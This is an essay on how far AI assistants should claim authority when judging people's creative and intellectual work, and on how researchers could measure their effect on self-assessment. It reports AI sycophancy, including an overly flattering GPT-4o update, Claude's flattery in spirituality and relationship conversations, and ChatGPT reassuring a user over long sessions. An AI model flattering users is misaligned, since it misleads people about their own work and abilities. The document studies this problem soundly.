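OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). The company measured compliance using 596 short conversations covering 225 clauses of the Spec (Guo and Wolfe, 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*). GPT-5 Thinking graded each reply five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and a reply counted as compliant if its median grade was 6 or 7. GPT-4o complied in 72 percent of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89 percent and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87 percent.

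We can learn little from these totals about how models give feedback on people's work. The test has fewer than three conversations per clause, so a single reply could completely change a model's score on any one clause, such as the one against flattery. The conversations are also short and simple, whereas Allan Brooks spent 300 hours with ChatGPT. Guo and Wolfe caution against taking the absolute scores too seriously and recommend using them to compare models. An OpenAI model did the grading, although people checked the grading instructions against sample replies.

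Outside researchers have run a similar audit. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against the developers' published rules, with the developers' own models as judges, and found compliance gaps of up to 20 percent. The paper notes that OpenAI's Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the April 2025 update made GPT-4o so flattering.

Claude's rate of sycophancy varies by subject, according to Anthropic. In a passage that Willison quotes, the company reports sycophantic behaviour in 38 percent of guidance conversations about spirituality and 25 percent of those about relationships, and describes both subjects as exceptions. OpenAI was still working on sycophancy in October 2026. On the day it published the new Spec, it updated GPT-6 for people on its Free and Go plans to "reduce overly flattering language", according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*.

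Following these rules more closely would not settle how much authority an assistant should claim. An assistant could follow them all and either tell the novelist flatly to hold the chapter back or list the chapter's faults and let her decide. At least four policies are defensible.

### Give a plain verdict when asked

An assistant could simply answer the question. Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) can be used to defend this policy. Raz, a legal philosopher, held that an authority is normally legitimate if people comply better with the reasons that already apply to them by following it than by judging for themselves. The novelist already has good reason to send her chapter when it is ready and to hold it back when it isn't. If the assistant can judge whether it is ready more reliably than she can, following its advice serves her own aims. The assistant doesn't have to be very good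 to meet this standard, because people are poor judges of their own ability.

Linda Zagzebski (2012) extended the idea to beliefs in *Epistemic Authority*. In her account, I am justified in taking a belief on someone's authority if I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to reach the truth that way than by working it out myself. Raz and Zagzebski agree that the authority's word should replace a person's own reasons on the question. Someone who weighs that word alongside their own reasons will sometimes overrule a better judge.

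The word "conscientiously" causes trouble for the novelist because she has never seen how often the assistant is right about chapters, and "It's ready" sounds the same whether the judgement behind it is good or bad. The assistant might meet Raz's standard, but she would have no way to know.

In a 2006 essay, *The Problem of Authority*, Raz added the condition that authority is legitimate only on matters where getting the answer right is more important than deciding for oneself. Most people would rather choose their own spouse than leave the choice to a more accurate judge. Deciding for oneself may also matter more when the question is whether to give up writing, but getting the answer right matters more when correcting a point-of-view slip.

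Supporters of plain verdicts can point out that the novelist asked for one. If the assistant refuses, she may ask a friend who is kinder but no better at judging the work. She is also free to ignore the verdict, and can read "I wouldn't send it yet" and still send the chapter that afternoon. That freedom is a good answer to the worry about her independence, but it doesn't help her decide when to ignore a verdict.

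### Give reasons and leave the verdict to the person

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey argues in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (2018) that experts should serve as advisers, whose opinions are evidence to weigh with everything else a person knows. Her main objection to Zagzebski's view is that people who let an expert's word replace all their own reasons have no way to notice when the expert is badly wrong. Brooks, for example, needed to weigh his brother's plea to snap out of it against ChatGPT's reassurance.

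A defender of Zagzebski can reply that Brooks was free to keep his reasons for doubting ChatGPT itself, and gives up only his own reasons about the mathematics. There is also a cost to weighing evidence badly. Suppose an assistant is right about whether chapters are ready 90 percent of the time, a writer is right 60 percent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They disagree about 42 percent of chapters, and in those cases the chance that the assistant is right is

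(0.9 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6) ≈ 0.86

If she always follows the assistant, she is right 90 percent of the time. If she weighs the evidence perfectly, she still always follows the assistant, though she should be less confident when they disagree. If she goes with her own judgment in half of their disagreements, she is right only 75 percent of the time.

Now suppose the assistant is right only 60 percent of the time, the same as she is. When they disagree, each is equally likely to be right, so she gains nothing by deferring. Both Zagzebski's policy and Lackey's therefore work much better if she knows how accurate the assistant is, but she usually doesn't know this. The assistant can partly make up for this by giving reasons, which she can check against the page.

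Judgements of art provide another argument for the adviser. In the *Critique of Judgment* (1790), Kant described a young poet whom neither the public nor his friends can persuade that his poem isn't beautiful. The poet changes his mind only after practice has sharpened his judgement, and Kant thought he was right not to change it on their word. Richard Wollheim, in the 1980 edition of *Art and its Objects*, called the general claim the Acquaintance Principle. It holds that judgements of aesthetic value must rest on first-hand experience and that one person can't pass them on to another, except within narrow limits.

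Robert Hopkins (2011) distinguishes two versions of this view in *How to Be a Pessimist about Aesthetic Testimony*. In the first, other people's word can't give anyone knowledge that a work is beautiful. In the second, which Hopkins prefers, it can, but a further norm forbids people to form their judgement that way. Other philosophers are more optimistic. Aaron Meskin (2004) suggests that people distrust testimony about art largely because so much of it is unreliable. If he is right, the problem is practical, and a good enough critic could overcome it.

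If Hopkins is right, even a perfectly accurate assistant shouldn't decide for the novelist whether her prose is beautiful. Arnold Isenberg argued in *Critical Communication* (1949) that a critic's reasons direct people's attention so that they come to see the work as the critic does. The assistant could still do this by quoting two sentences with the same rhythm, so that she can hear the monotony for herself. But her question about agents asks for a prediction of what other people will do, so even a strict follower of Wollheim can take the answer on someone else's word.

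An adviser's reasons can mislead a person more than a verdict would. In the experiments on flattery and number puzzles, selected evidence changed people's beliefs more than compliments did. A writer who is told "It's good" knows that this is an opinion, but if she reads three quotations chosen to support that opinion, she may feel that she reached it herself. An adviser can reduce this risk by presenting the best evidence on each side.

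Some assistants may also use the adviser's role to avoid answering, but Lackey's advisers state their opinions. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* calls for models that help people "make their own best decisions" and also give them critical feedback. The novelist can still decide for herself after the assistant has told her what it would do.

### Claim authority in proportion to accuracy

A third policy follows almost directly from the idea of warranted authority. An assistant should speak firmly about the kinds of judgement it has proved good at, and tentatively about the rest. This gives people the information that the first two policies assumed they had. If the assistant is firm about a gap in a proof and tentative about a poem, and its record justifies the difference, people can use its tone to decide how far to trust it.

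Records of an assistant's accuracy are scarcest for the questions people most want answered. A researcher can count how often an assistant finds the error in a proof, but can't easily count how often it judges talent correctly.

Records also go out of date quickly. Releasebot reports that OpenAI began releasing GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July 2026 and plans to retire it from ordinary chats on 23 December, less than six months later. If researchers tested a model's judgments by having a hundred novelists submit their books to agents, the model might be retired before all the replies arrived. The next model may be more accurate, but its accuracy may have changed more for code than for fiction. A record can also come from the wrong setting. GPT-4o marked anonymous school essays harshly, but that didn't show how it would respond to an author who hoped for good news.

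Developers could deal with much of this by repeating the same tests on every new model, using conversations in which a hopeful author asks for an opinion. They could also test smaller judgements that anyone can mark right or wrong, such as "The first conflict comes on page nine". A model can build up a record on thousands of these in a day. Under the policy, the assistant should claim very little authority for judgements with no record at all. Many people will dislike this, and the assistant may sound less impressive than a rival that claims more.

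A company has a commercial reason to resist that, and it helps decide which tests count as proof. If the same company trains the assistant, picks the test and supplies the grader, as in the Model Spec test, the claim to accuracy needs an outside check, such as a reference panel the company doesn't choose.

### Let the user choose

People want different things from a reader. One novelist is about to pay for an editor and wants to hear about every fault, while another has just started writing again after a bereavement and mainly wants a reason to continue. If a company picks one manner for both, it will suit at most one of them. In the October 2025 Spec, OpenAI put as many instructions as it could at the lowest level of authority, partly to avoid being paternalistic.

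The main objection is that people can choose an assistant's tone but not its accuracy. Asking for brutal honesty lowers all the scores without necessarily separating good chapters from bad ones. Asking for encouragement is riskier, because people tend to see a flattering chatbot as unbiased. The novelist might ask for encouragement on Monday, when she needs it, and on Friday treat the praise as evidence that the chapter is ready. On Raz's account, her consent doesn't help much, because agreeing to follow an unreliable assistant doesn't make it more reliable.

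The policy is more defensible if it separates the judgement from its delivery. The user could decide whether to hear an overall verdict, how blunt it should be and which faults to leave for later, but the assessment itself would stay the same. OpenAI takes a roughly similar approach to truthfulness and objectivity. Its rules on them are defaults that only an explicit instruction can change, and OpenAI says they shouldn't "quietly drift based on vibes". A writer who has typed "just encourage me" at least knows what kind of answer she is getting.

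Assistants now carry information from one conversation to the next, so a remembered request for kindness could soften an assessment that she means to rely on a month later, and she may not know it. Mowshowitz notes that the October 2026 Spec includes new guidance on using such context without overgeneralising from it. As a simple precaution, an assistant giving feedback on work could mention the old preference and ask whether it still applies.

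### One judge for millions of people

A teacher with odd taste affects a few hundred students over a career, while a popular assistant can give the same odd judgement to millions of people in a week. In Claude's constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to be careful about nudging people towards its own views because it talks to so many at once.

Relying on one assistant at scale does harm even if the assistant is as accurate as a person. Suppose human readers wrongly reject 20 percent of good chapters, and their mistakes are independent. If 10,000 people with good chapters each ask three readers, the chance of three wrong rejections is 0.2³ = 0.008, so all three readers reject about 80 writers. Now suppose an assistant also rejects 20 percent of good chapters, but always the same ones, perhaps those that start slowly. If all three readers repeat the assistant's opinion, they reject 2,000 writers.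 A single opinion is wrong equally often in both cases, but with the assistant a second opinion no longer helps, and the writers it wrongly rejects all write the same kind of book.

*The Algorithmic Leviathan* (Creel and Hellman, 2022) examines the ethics of arbitrary hiring rules. One employer's arbitrary rule may do little harm, since the people it rejects can apply elsewhere, but if every employer uses the same rule, it shuts the same people out everywhere. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows mathematically that firms can make worse hires overall when they all use one algorithm, even if it is more accurate than each firm's own judgement.

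Using several assistants helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong on one set of test questions, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. A novelist who shows her chapter to ChatGPT and then to Gemini therefore gets a second opinion that is only partly independent of the first.

When many people rely on the same assistant, their tastes can converge as well as their errors. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) had about 300 people write very short stories, some of them with ideas from GPT-4. Readers found the stories written with AI ideas more creative on average, but those stories were also more alike. The AI in that experiment suggested ideas rather than judging finished work, but an assistant that tells every novelist to bring the first conflict forward could have a similar effect.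 Each novelist might benefit from the advice, while readers would have a less varied choice of books.

Human judges share tastes too, especially if they trained at the same places and buy for the same market. And a company can correct one model for everyone at once. OpenAI began withdrawing the flattering version of GPT-4o within days, much faster than anyone could retrain ten thousand indulgent writing teachers. But somebody has to notice the fault first. People noticed the flattery because it was absurd, whereas a slight prejudice against slow openings would be much harder to spot, since each writer sees only the reply to her own work.

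Scale is therefore a much stronger argument against verdicts of taste than against verdicts on proofs. If a million students hear that they can't divide by zero, nobody loses a valuable alternative. Giving reasons helps with taste, because a writer who likes slow openings can read the objection and keep hers. But reasons don't fully solve the problem, given that AI comments on school essays covered a narrower range than teachers' comments did. Matching authority to accuracy wouldn't solve it alone, because a model could predict the average editor perfectly and still push every book towards that editor's taste.

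### A proof, a chapter and an aptitude

The four policies lead to similar replies about a proof and to very different ones about a person.

| Policy | A student's proof | The novelist's chapter | "Am I clever enough for medical school?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain verdict | "It fails at step four." | "Don't send it yet." | "Yes" or "No" |
| Adviser | Explains why step four fails | Shows where readers may get lost and lets her decide | Explains what admission depends on and lets the person decide |
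| In proportion to accuracy | Firm about the error | Firm about the slip on page three, cautious about agents, and more cautious still about quality | Doesn't rate the person's ability |
| User's choice | A verdict, a hint or a full correction | A verdict or notes, gentle or blunt | Any form of answer, based on the same thin evidence |

Suppose a student's proof divides by x − y at step four, although x and y may be equal. The assistant can say flatly that the proof fails there, because the student can check the step and the reason is the same for everyone. When it finds nothing wrong, it should say "I found no error" rather than "This is correct", because it may have missed an error in its one reading. For a proof that matters, the student could have software check a version written in Lean. A student who wants to learn may prefer to hear only that something goes wrong between steps three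 and five, and the assistant can hold back the details without changing its judgement.

The novelist's one question contains several, so the chapter calls for different degrees of authority within one reply. The assistant can state the point-of-view slip as firmly as the division by zero, but it can only forecast how agents will respond. Wollheim and Hopkins would have her judge the prose's beauty from her own reading, and this is also where one model's taste could do the most harm across many writers. So a good reply can include a plain recommendation, such as waiting until she has fixed page three, as long as it gives the reason and doesn't sound as firm about agents or beauty as it does about the slip. The assistant can put the recommendation first or leave it out if she asks.

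A plain verdict on someone's aptitude is hard to defend. It fails Raz's first condition, because nobody has shown that an assistant can judge a stranger's intelligence from a chat better than the stranger can. It may also fail the second, since what to attempt in life is partly a person's own choice, and some people reasonably attempt things they will probably fail at. A user's request for a verdict doesn't solve these problems, because "Just give me a straight yes or no" changes the form of the answer without telling the assistant anything more about the user's aptitude.

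An assistant that declines to rate the person can still be direct about what it knows. If the person shares a score from a timed practice test, the assistant can compare it with the scores of students the school admitted last year and say plainly if it is well below the usual range. This judgement covers only one test on one day, and the person can check it against the school's published figures and improve on the score by retaking the test.

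## How could the effect on self-assessment be measured?

Researchers could ask people how good they think their work is, show them an assistant's assessment and then ask again. They would also need a reference panel to rate the same work blind, because people's second estimates may be more or less accurate than their first. Many studies of AI feedback instead measure whether people liked or trusted the assistant, which is easier but doesn't show how the feedback affected their self-assessment.

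### Why satisfaction and trust are not enough

Satisfaction is an unreliable measure, because a novelist can be delighted with an assessment that has misled her and dislike a frank one that does her work no harm. In Naveed and Fain's experiments, people were less satisfied with the frank assistant, although the emails they revised with it ended up about as good.

Mood is also a poor measure of the effect on self-assessment. In *Understanding and Supporting Peer Review Using AI-reframed Positive Summary* (2025), people who received critical comments on their writing felt better when the comments came with an AI-written positive summary. But their confidence in their writing still tended to fall, and the summary had no detectable effect on how much it fell.

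Trust surveys measure what people think of an assistant, which may differ from how much it influences them. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real quarrel with a chatbot that took their side. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. They trusted the chatbot 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations less than people who saw no banner. But they felt about as much in the right and were no more willing to make amends, so a trust survey alone would have made the banner look successful. The experiment doesn't rule out a small benefit, since the 95 percent interval for the reduction in how right people felt extends to about 0.2 standard deviations.

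Trust and reliance are related, but too loosely for a measure of one to replace a measure of the other. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on AI-assisted fact-checking, people's trust in the system had a correlation of 0.43 with how often they followed its advice, so it accounted for only 18 percent of the variation. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) were openly sceptical of AI's competence but relied on it heavily.

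People can rate feedback lower but act on it more. Yu (2026), in *Students’ psychological biases towards teacher and AI-generated feedback*, gave 52 advanced learners of Chinese the same feedback on an essay someone else had written. Half believed the feedback came from a teacher and half believed it came from an AI. The AI group rated it slightly lower, though not significantly, but made significantly more revisions.

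### Four numbers

Suppose a writer has finished a short story. Everyone rates it by percentile, so a rating of 60 means that it is better than 60 percent of stories by similar writers. The researchers need four numbers:

- *before*, the writer's estimate before she sees the assessment
- *advice*, the assistant's rating
- *after*, her estimate once she has read the assessment
- *panel*, the reference panel's pooled rating

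Three of these give the weight of advice, the measure that Logg and colleagues used when people guessed a stranger's weight:

weight of advice = (after − before) / (advice − before)

Weight of advice measures how much authority people attribute to an adviser by how far they move from their own estimate towards the adviser's. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 sets of data on 17,296 people, who revised numerical estimates such as the distance between two cities. People moved 32 percent of the way when the adviser's description suggested poor advice, 37 percent when it was neutral and 48 percent when it suggested good advice.

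The fourth number shows whether the writer was right to change her estimate. In the table, she starts with the same estimate in both cases, but the assistant gives her different ratings.

| | The assistant says 90 | The assistant says 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 60 | 60 |
| After | 81 | 53 |
| Weight of advice | 21 / 30 = 0.7 | −7 / −10 = 0.7 |
| Panel | 55 | 55 |
| Error before | 5 | 5 |
| Error after | 26 | 2 |

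She defers equally in both cases, but the rating of 90 makes her error five times as large and the rating of 50 more than halves it. Her new error is a mixture of her old one and the assistant's:

after − panel = (1 − weight) × (before − panel) + weight × (advice − panel)

With the rating of 90, the error in the person's revised self-assessment is 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 35 = 26. With the rating of 50, it is 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × (−5) = −2. So deference helps or harms depending on how accurate the assistant is, and a study that measured only the weight of advice would treat the two cases as the same.

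The same arithmetic gives a number for warranted authority. If writers and the assistant make unrelated errors, and neither leans towards high or low ratings, writers will do best on average with

best weight = (writers' typical error)² / [(writers' typical error)² + (assistant's typical error)²]

If the writer and the assistant are both typically wrong by 20 points, the best weight is 0.5. If the assistant is typically wrong by 40, the best weight falls to 400 / (400 + 1,600) = 0.2. Writers who gave that assistant a weight of 0.7 would have a typical error of about 29 points, up from 20 without it. At a weight of 0.2, their typical error would be about 18. The difference between the weight people give and the best weight shows how far they over-trust or under-trust the assistant. To find the best weight, a writer would have to know both how accurate she is and how accurate the assistant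 is. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* also treats the ability to judge each of these as essential to using advice well.

### The closest existing experiments

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have calculated the weight of advice for AI judgements of people's own work. The closest study, *Performance-Feedback* (Benoît, Perry and Reuben, 2026), is about human feedback. In it, 847 people in the UK wrote a short piece about a picture and predicted the average grade, from 1 to 5, that ten evaluators would give it. Most of the writers then read one evaluator's comments, without the grade, and many of them predicted their average again. The researchers collected the data in August 2022, before ChatGPT existed, so nobody could have used it to write the pieces or the comments.

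The writers saw no number, so the researchers used the evaluator's hidden grade as the advice. Among 561 writers, predictions moved about 45 percent of the way towards it, and good news didn't have a significantly stronger effect than bad news. Feedback to the writers on an essay graded 2 was about as positive as confidential comments on an essay graded 3, and the writers seem to have allowed for this leniency. People have a lifetime of practice at interpreting polite human feedback, but may not know how much a particular assistant overpraises.

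The experiment also shows why researchers should record whether people overestimate or underestimate themselves. Women underestimated their grades by 0.27 points on average, while men overestimated theirs by 0.06, an error that could be due to chance. An assistant that slightly overrated everyone might therefore make women's self-assessments more accurate on average and men's less accurate.

Other researchers have tested automated ratings of people's own ideas. *Artificial Intelligence Enhances Human Creativity Through Real-Time Evaluative Feedback* reports experiments with 554 people online and 36,198 visitors to a museum exhibit. AI feedback made their ideas and sketches more original, partly by changing how original people thought their own ideas were. de Chantal, Houde-Labrecque and colleagues gave some of 230 people automated feedback on originality while they thought of new uses for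 objects. The feedback made their ideas more original, even after it stopped. It didn't make people better at judging those ideas, but they were already fairly accurate, which left little room for improvement. These experiments mainly tested whether feedback improves ideas, so they don't settle how far people will move towards an AI's rating of a story.

*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) measured how much weight people gave to advice when making forecasts. On average, they gave a weight of 0.41 to a personal AI and 0.44 to a human expert. These figures may not carry over to self-assessment, because a writer, unlike a forecaster, has a particular reason to want one answer.

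### An experiment with people's own stories

Researchers could recruit people who have each finished a short story. Using one kind of work lets the same panel judge all of it. Participants should hand in their stories before they learn who will assess them, because people may behave differently when they expect an AI assessor. *AI assessment changes human behavior* reports that people presented themselves as slightly more analytical when they expected an AI to assess them than when they expected a human.

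Ten experienced editors then rate each story without knowing who wrote it. They have to finish before the assistant's assessments go out, because the researchers need the editors' ratings to decide which assessments are accurate.

Next, each participant answers two questions: "How many of 100 stories in this study would experienced editors rank below yours?" and "How many of 100 writers in this study have less ability than you?" The panel can check only the first answer. Unless a writer submits several more pieces, the experiment can show that an assistant changed her view of her talent, but not whether her new view is more accurate. She should also give a range for each answer, because an assistant that agrees with her may make her more confident in her estimate without changing it.

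A computer then assigns each participant at random to one of eight versions of an assessment. Three features vary independently.

| Feature | One version | The other version |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A rating close to the panel's | A rating about 25 points too high |
| Claimed authority | "This story is better than 70 percent of comparable work." | "I'd guess that this story is better than about 70 percent of comparable work, but that's only my impression." |
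| Referral | Advice to show the story to two readers of the genre and ask where they lost interest | Two sentences of similar length about the story's setting |

Researchers should vary these features independently because they usually occur together. Real assistants may sound surer when they have more evidence, so a researcher who only compared confident replies with tentative ones couldn't tell whether people were responding to the tone or to the quality of the judgement. Stories that the panel puts above the 75th percentile can't get a rating 25 points too high, so the researchers should remove them before assigning anyone to a group.

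Two more groups make the results easier to interpret. One rereads the story and answers the questions again without an assessment, as some of the writers did in the experiment by Benoît and colleagues. People may think less of a story when they reread it after a week, whatever an assistant tells them.

The other extra group gets the same text as one of the eight versions, but with a human editor's name on it, which isolates the effect of the source. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, people relied on AI advisers 83 percent of the time and on human advisers 65 percent. But the advisers wrote their own messages, so the AI may have had more influence because its arguments were better.

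In *Same Feedback, Different Source*, Morris and Maes (2026) had 148 people write code for simple graphics, and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all the feedback. Participants received it under an AI label after five seconds, an AI label after 60 seconds, or a teaching assistant's label after 60 seconds. People who waited longer for AI-labeled feedback wrote more complex code, so an experiment that delivered AI feedback at once and human feedback later would have mixed up the effects of the delay and the label.

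A serious weakness of Morris and Maes's human label was that 46 percent of the people who saw it didn't believe it. Those who believed it or weren't sure spent more time on the task than people who got equally slow AI feedback. The disbelievers wrote simpler code than people who knew their feedback came from an AI. But belief wasn't randomly assigned, so believers and disbelievers may have differed in other ways, even though Morris and Maes found no differences at the start. The safest comparison includes everyone who saw the label, whether or not they believed it.

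The researchers might make the label more believable by having an editor read every assessment meant for these two groups before anyone else sees it. They would keep only those the editor approves as fair, then tell one group that an AI wrote the text and the other that an editor approved it. Both statements would be true, although the second leaves out the AI's part.

After reading the assessment, participants answer the same questions about the story and their ability. They then make a real choice to revise the story and have the panel judge it again, enter it in a competition with a small fee, withdraw it, or book a free conversation with a human reader. Benoît and colleagues similarly offered some writers a chance to revise and others a chance to compete for a bonus. Bookings show whether a referral worked, and the source of the assessment may affect them too. In *Source matters, AI anxiety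 less so*, people's openness to asking their supervisor for help depended on whether their performance feedback came from a human, an AI or both.

Questions about trust and satisfaction come last. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* gives the usual reason, that asking them earlier might influence the behaviour researchers want to measure.

Six months later, the researchers ask for the self-assessments again and find out who has revised, submitted or abandoned the story, shown it to another person, or written anything new. They need this delay to measure giving up, because someone who withdraws one story may start a better one the next day.

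A follow-up is also important because immediate effects may not last. Hedrih describes how flattering chatbots raised people's ratings of themselves after a single conversation about politics. But in the three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who regularly discussed personal matters with an agreeable AI didn't rate themselves significantly higher relative to the average person than those who used a neutral one (a difference of 0.06 standard deviations). The topics and questions were different, so this doesn't prove that the effect fades, but it is a reason not to assume that it lasts.

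If participants send in new stories at the follow-up, the panel may judge them by different standards than it used for the originals. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) tested for such changes by having scientists rate the same research idea on two occasions. The panel could rate a few of the original stories again, mixed in with the new ones. If those stories score 5 points lower than before, the editors have become stricter.

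### How many people?

Suppose that people's final ratings of their stories have a standard deviation of 20 points and that researchers want to detect a difference of 5 points between two groups. They accept a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and want an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it is real, known as 80 percent power. The number of people in each group is then

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20² / 5² ≈ 251

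The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5 percent risk and the 80 percent power. For a difference of 0.15 standard deviations, the same formula gives about 700 people per group, which is how many Ibrahim and colleagues recruited for their experiment on warnings.

A 5-point difference is a sensible target because it corresponds to a small weight of advice. The inflated ratings are about 25 points higher than the accurate ones, so if people give them a weight of 0.2, the average final ratings will differ by 0.2 × 25 = 5 points. If people give AI assessments a weight of 0.45, as they did with human feedback, the difference will be about 11 points and 50 people per group will be enough. Views of ability will probably change less than views of a single story, so the larger groups are still worthwhile.

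To have ten groups of 250 after six months, the researchers would have to start with 3,125 people if a fifth of them don't reply. Benoît and colleagues lost only 22 of 900 writers between stages, but their experiment took three weeks and they paid only those who finished. People who have given up writing may be the least likely to answer an email about their writing, which would make a discouraging assessment look harmless. Paying people to answer a single question ("Have you written any fiction since March?") could reach some of them.

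Groups of this size can also show whether the effect of one feature depends on another, for example whether confident wording has a larger effect when the rating is wrong. This requires comparing two differences, which takes about twice as many people per group as comparing two averages. The researchers can reach that number by combining groups that differ only in whether they contain a referral. This gives four groups of 500, which is almost exactly enough to detect a 5-point gap between the two differences.

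The panel is the expensive part, because ten editors spending ten minutes each on 2,500 stories would need more than 4,000 hours in total. A cheaper study could test only whether accuracy, claimed authority and referral matter on average. Researchers would then compare half the participants with the other half for each question, so eight groups of about 63, or roughly 500 people altogether, would be enough. Adjusting for people's first ratings could reduce that number by about half if the first and second ratings have a correlation of 0.7.

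### What could spoil the results

Panel members may disagree so much that their average means little. Suppose any two editors' ratings have a correlation of 0.3. The reliability of an average of k editors is

k × 0.3 / [1 + (k − 1) × 0.3]

which is 0.56 for three editors and 0.81 for ten. Even with ten, a story's percentile would typically be wrong by roughly 13 points. An error of 5 points, like the writer's first one in the table, therefore means nothing for one person and becomes informative only as an average over hundreds. Benoît and colleagues reported an agreement of 0.80 among their evaluators, on a scale where 1 is perfect. But they gave the evaluators explicit criteria and paid a bonus for matching the most common grade, so some of the agreement may have come from guessing what others would say.

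Participants who rate themselves twice, with an AI's opinion in between, will probably also suspect that the researchers are interested in the change. Some will change their rating to be helpful, and others will keep it the same to avoid seeming gullible. Researchers can hide the important questions among others about the story's plot and style, and ask at the end what people thought the study was about. They can also have a random half of each group skip the first self-assessment. If both halves give similar final ratings, the first self-assessment had little effect.

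The weight of advice is unreliable when the advice is close to the person's first estimate, because the formula divides by the difference between them. If the writer and the assistant both say 60, the formula divides by zero. If she says 60, the assistant says 61 and she moves to 64, her weight is 4, although she has hardly changed her mind. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* excludes cases in which the advice differed from the first estimate by less than five units, and treats weights below 0 as 0 and weights above 1 as 1. This keeps extreme values out of the average but hides defiance. If a writer at 60 hears 40 and angrily moves to 70, her weight is −0.5, but this method would record it as 0, as if she had ignored the advice.

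A weight for the whole group avoids the problem, because it doesn't divide by any one person's gap:

group weight = difference in average final ratings / difference in average advice

If the accurate ratings average 50 and the inflated ones 75, and the writers' final ratings average 55 and 65 respectively, the group weight is 10 / 25 = 0.4. Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, so this calculation doesn't need the writers' first ratings. The group weight can't show which writers deferred, so a study should report individual weights as well. According to the review *Advice from artificial intelligence*, researchers don't yet know how closely different measures of advice use agree.

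Models can change during a study that lasts months, so the researchers could generate and store every assessment before the first participant reads one. Ibrahim and colleagues, whose participants talked to the chatbot live, instead used a date-stamped version of GPT-4o. Participants can't argue with a stored assessment, however. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* reports that live conversations with an AI changed people's answers much more often than a one-line hint did. An experiment with stored assessments may therefore underestimate the effect on a writer who asks "Are you sure?" five times. The results will also describe a model that people may no longer use, so researchers should publish the assessments to let others repeat the study with a newer model.

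The hardest problem is the ethics of giving people false feedback. Inflated praise could lead someone to pay for a competition or leave a job, and false criticism could make someone stop writing. This design leaves out false criticism. Many writers in the accurate groups will have overrated their stories, so the researchers can study how people respond to bad news that is true. To get inflated praise without inventing it, they could tell the assistant that the author loves the story, which tends to make its feedback warmer, and use the replies that are about 25 points too high. The risk to participants would then be one they already take when they use an assistant at home.

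The researchers should correct the praise on the same day, before anyone pays a competition fee. Ibrahim and colleagues told their participants afterwards that the chatbot had taken their side because it was instructed to, not because it had judged them. People can keep false beliefs about their ability even after being told the feedback was false, so the correction should also explain why such beliefs persist and include the panel's real rating. For people who got inflated ratings, the follow-up can therefore measure only what remains of the effect after a careful correction, which ordinary users of assistants don't get.

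### Usage logs, school trials and simulated users

An experiment of this kind is slow and somewhat artificial, since participants know they are in a study and didn't choose when to ask for an opinion. Three other methods avoid some of these problems.

| Method | What it is good for | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Usage logs | What people ask in ordinary life, including rare and extreme cases | Their private estimates, the quality of the work and what they do next |
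| School trials | Real work, real grades and effects over a term | Much of the control over accuracy and wording |
| Simulated users | How an assistant's assessments vary with the user's hopes or persistence | Any real self-assessment |

Usage logs are by far the largest source of data. The analysis of 1.5 million Claude conversations found explicit deference in about six of every thousand, and an experiment with 2,500 people could not estimate so low a rate well. But as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* points out, conversation records include what users write next and omit most of their beliefs and later decisions. A company could partly fill that gap by asking a small random sample of consenting users to rate their own work before and after the assistant's reply. It would still need a panel to judge the work.

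Schools already have some of what the experiment needs, because students hand in work, predict their marks and then receive them from teachers who follow a common guide. In *Student Evaluation of Repeated AI Feedback Across a Semester of Writing*, Karjus and colleagues (2026) followed students who got AI feedback throughout a term and concluded that students benefit from it only if they learn to use it selectively and critically. Researchers can use a descriptive study like this to see habits develop over months, which they can't do in an hour-long experiment, but without a comparison group they can't tell what the AI caused.

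A randomised trial can measure the effect if it records how people assess their own work. In *As effective as the teacher, but less motivating*, AI and teacher feedback improved students' essays about equally compared with no feedback, but students were less motivated after feedback from the AI. The improvement was linked to how deeply students engaged with the feedback, not to their confidence in their own writing. A school that recorded only essay marks would therefore learn little about self-assessment.

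School trials often need more people than their design suggests. Students in the same class share a teacher and show one another their feedback, so researchers may have to assign whole classes to one version. If classes have 25 students and the correlation between classmates' results is 0.1, the number of students has to increase by a factor of

1 + (25 − 1) × 0.1 = 3.4

and 250 per group becomes about 850. Similarly, the trial of AI-assisted feedback by Lu and colleagues had 354 students but only 11 teaching assistants, according to the University of Michigan, so a few unusually good or careless assistants could have affected the result. A school also can't reasonably give students false assessments before an exam. It could compare an ordinary assistant with one that has proved more accurate, or vary only the wording and the referral.

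Simulating users, with a script or another model playing the person, is the cheapest method and the easiest to repeat. Researchers can submit the same story a thousand times, with a proud author, a modest one and one who keeps objecting, and measure how much the assistant's rating changes. They can repeat the test on every new model within a day. But a model that plays a novelist and raises its self-rating from 60 to 81 has no view of its own talent to change, so the increase shows only how the model predicts a novelist would behave.

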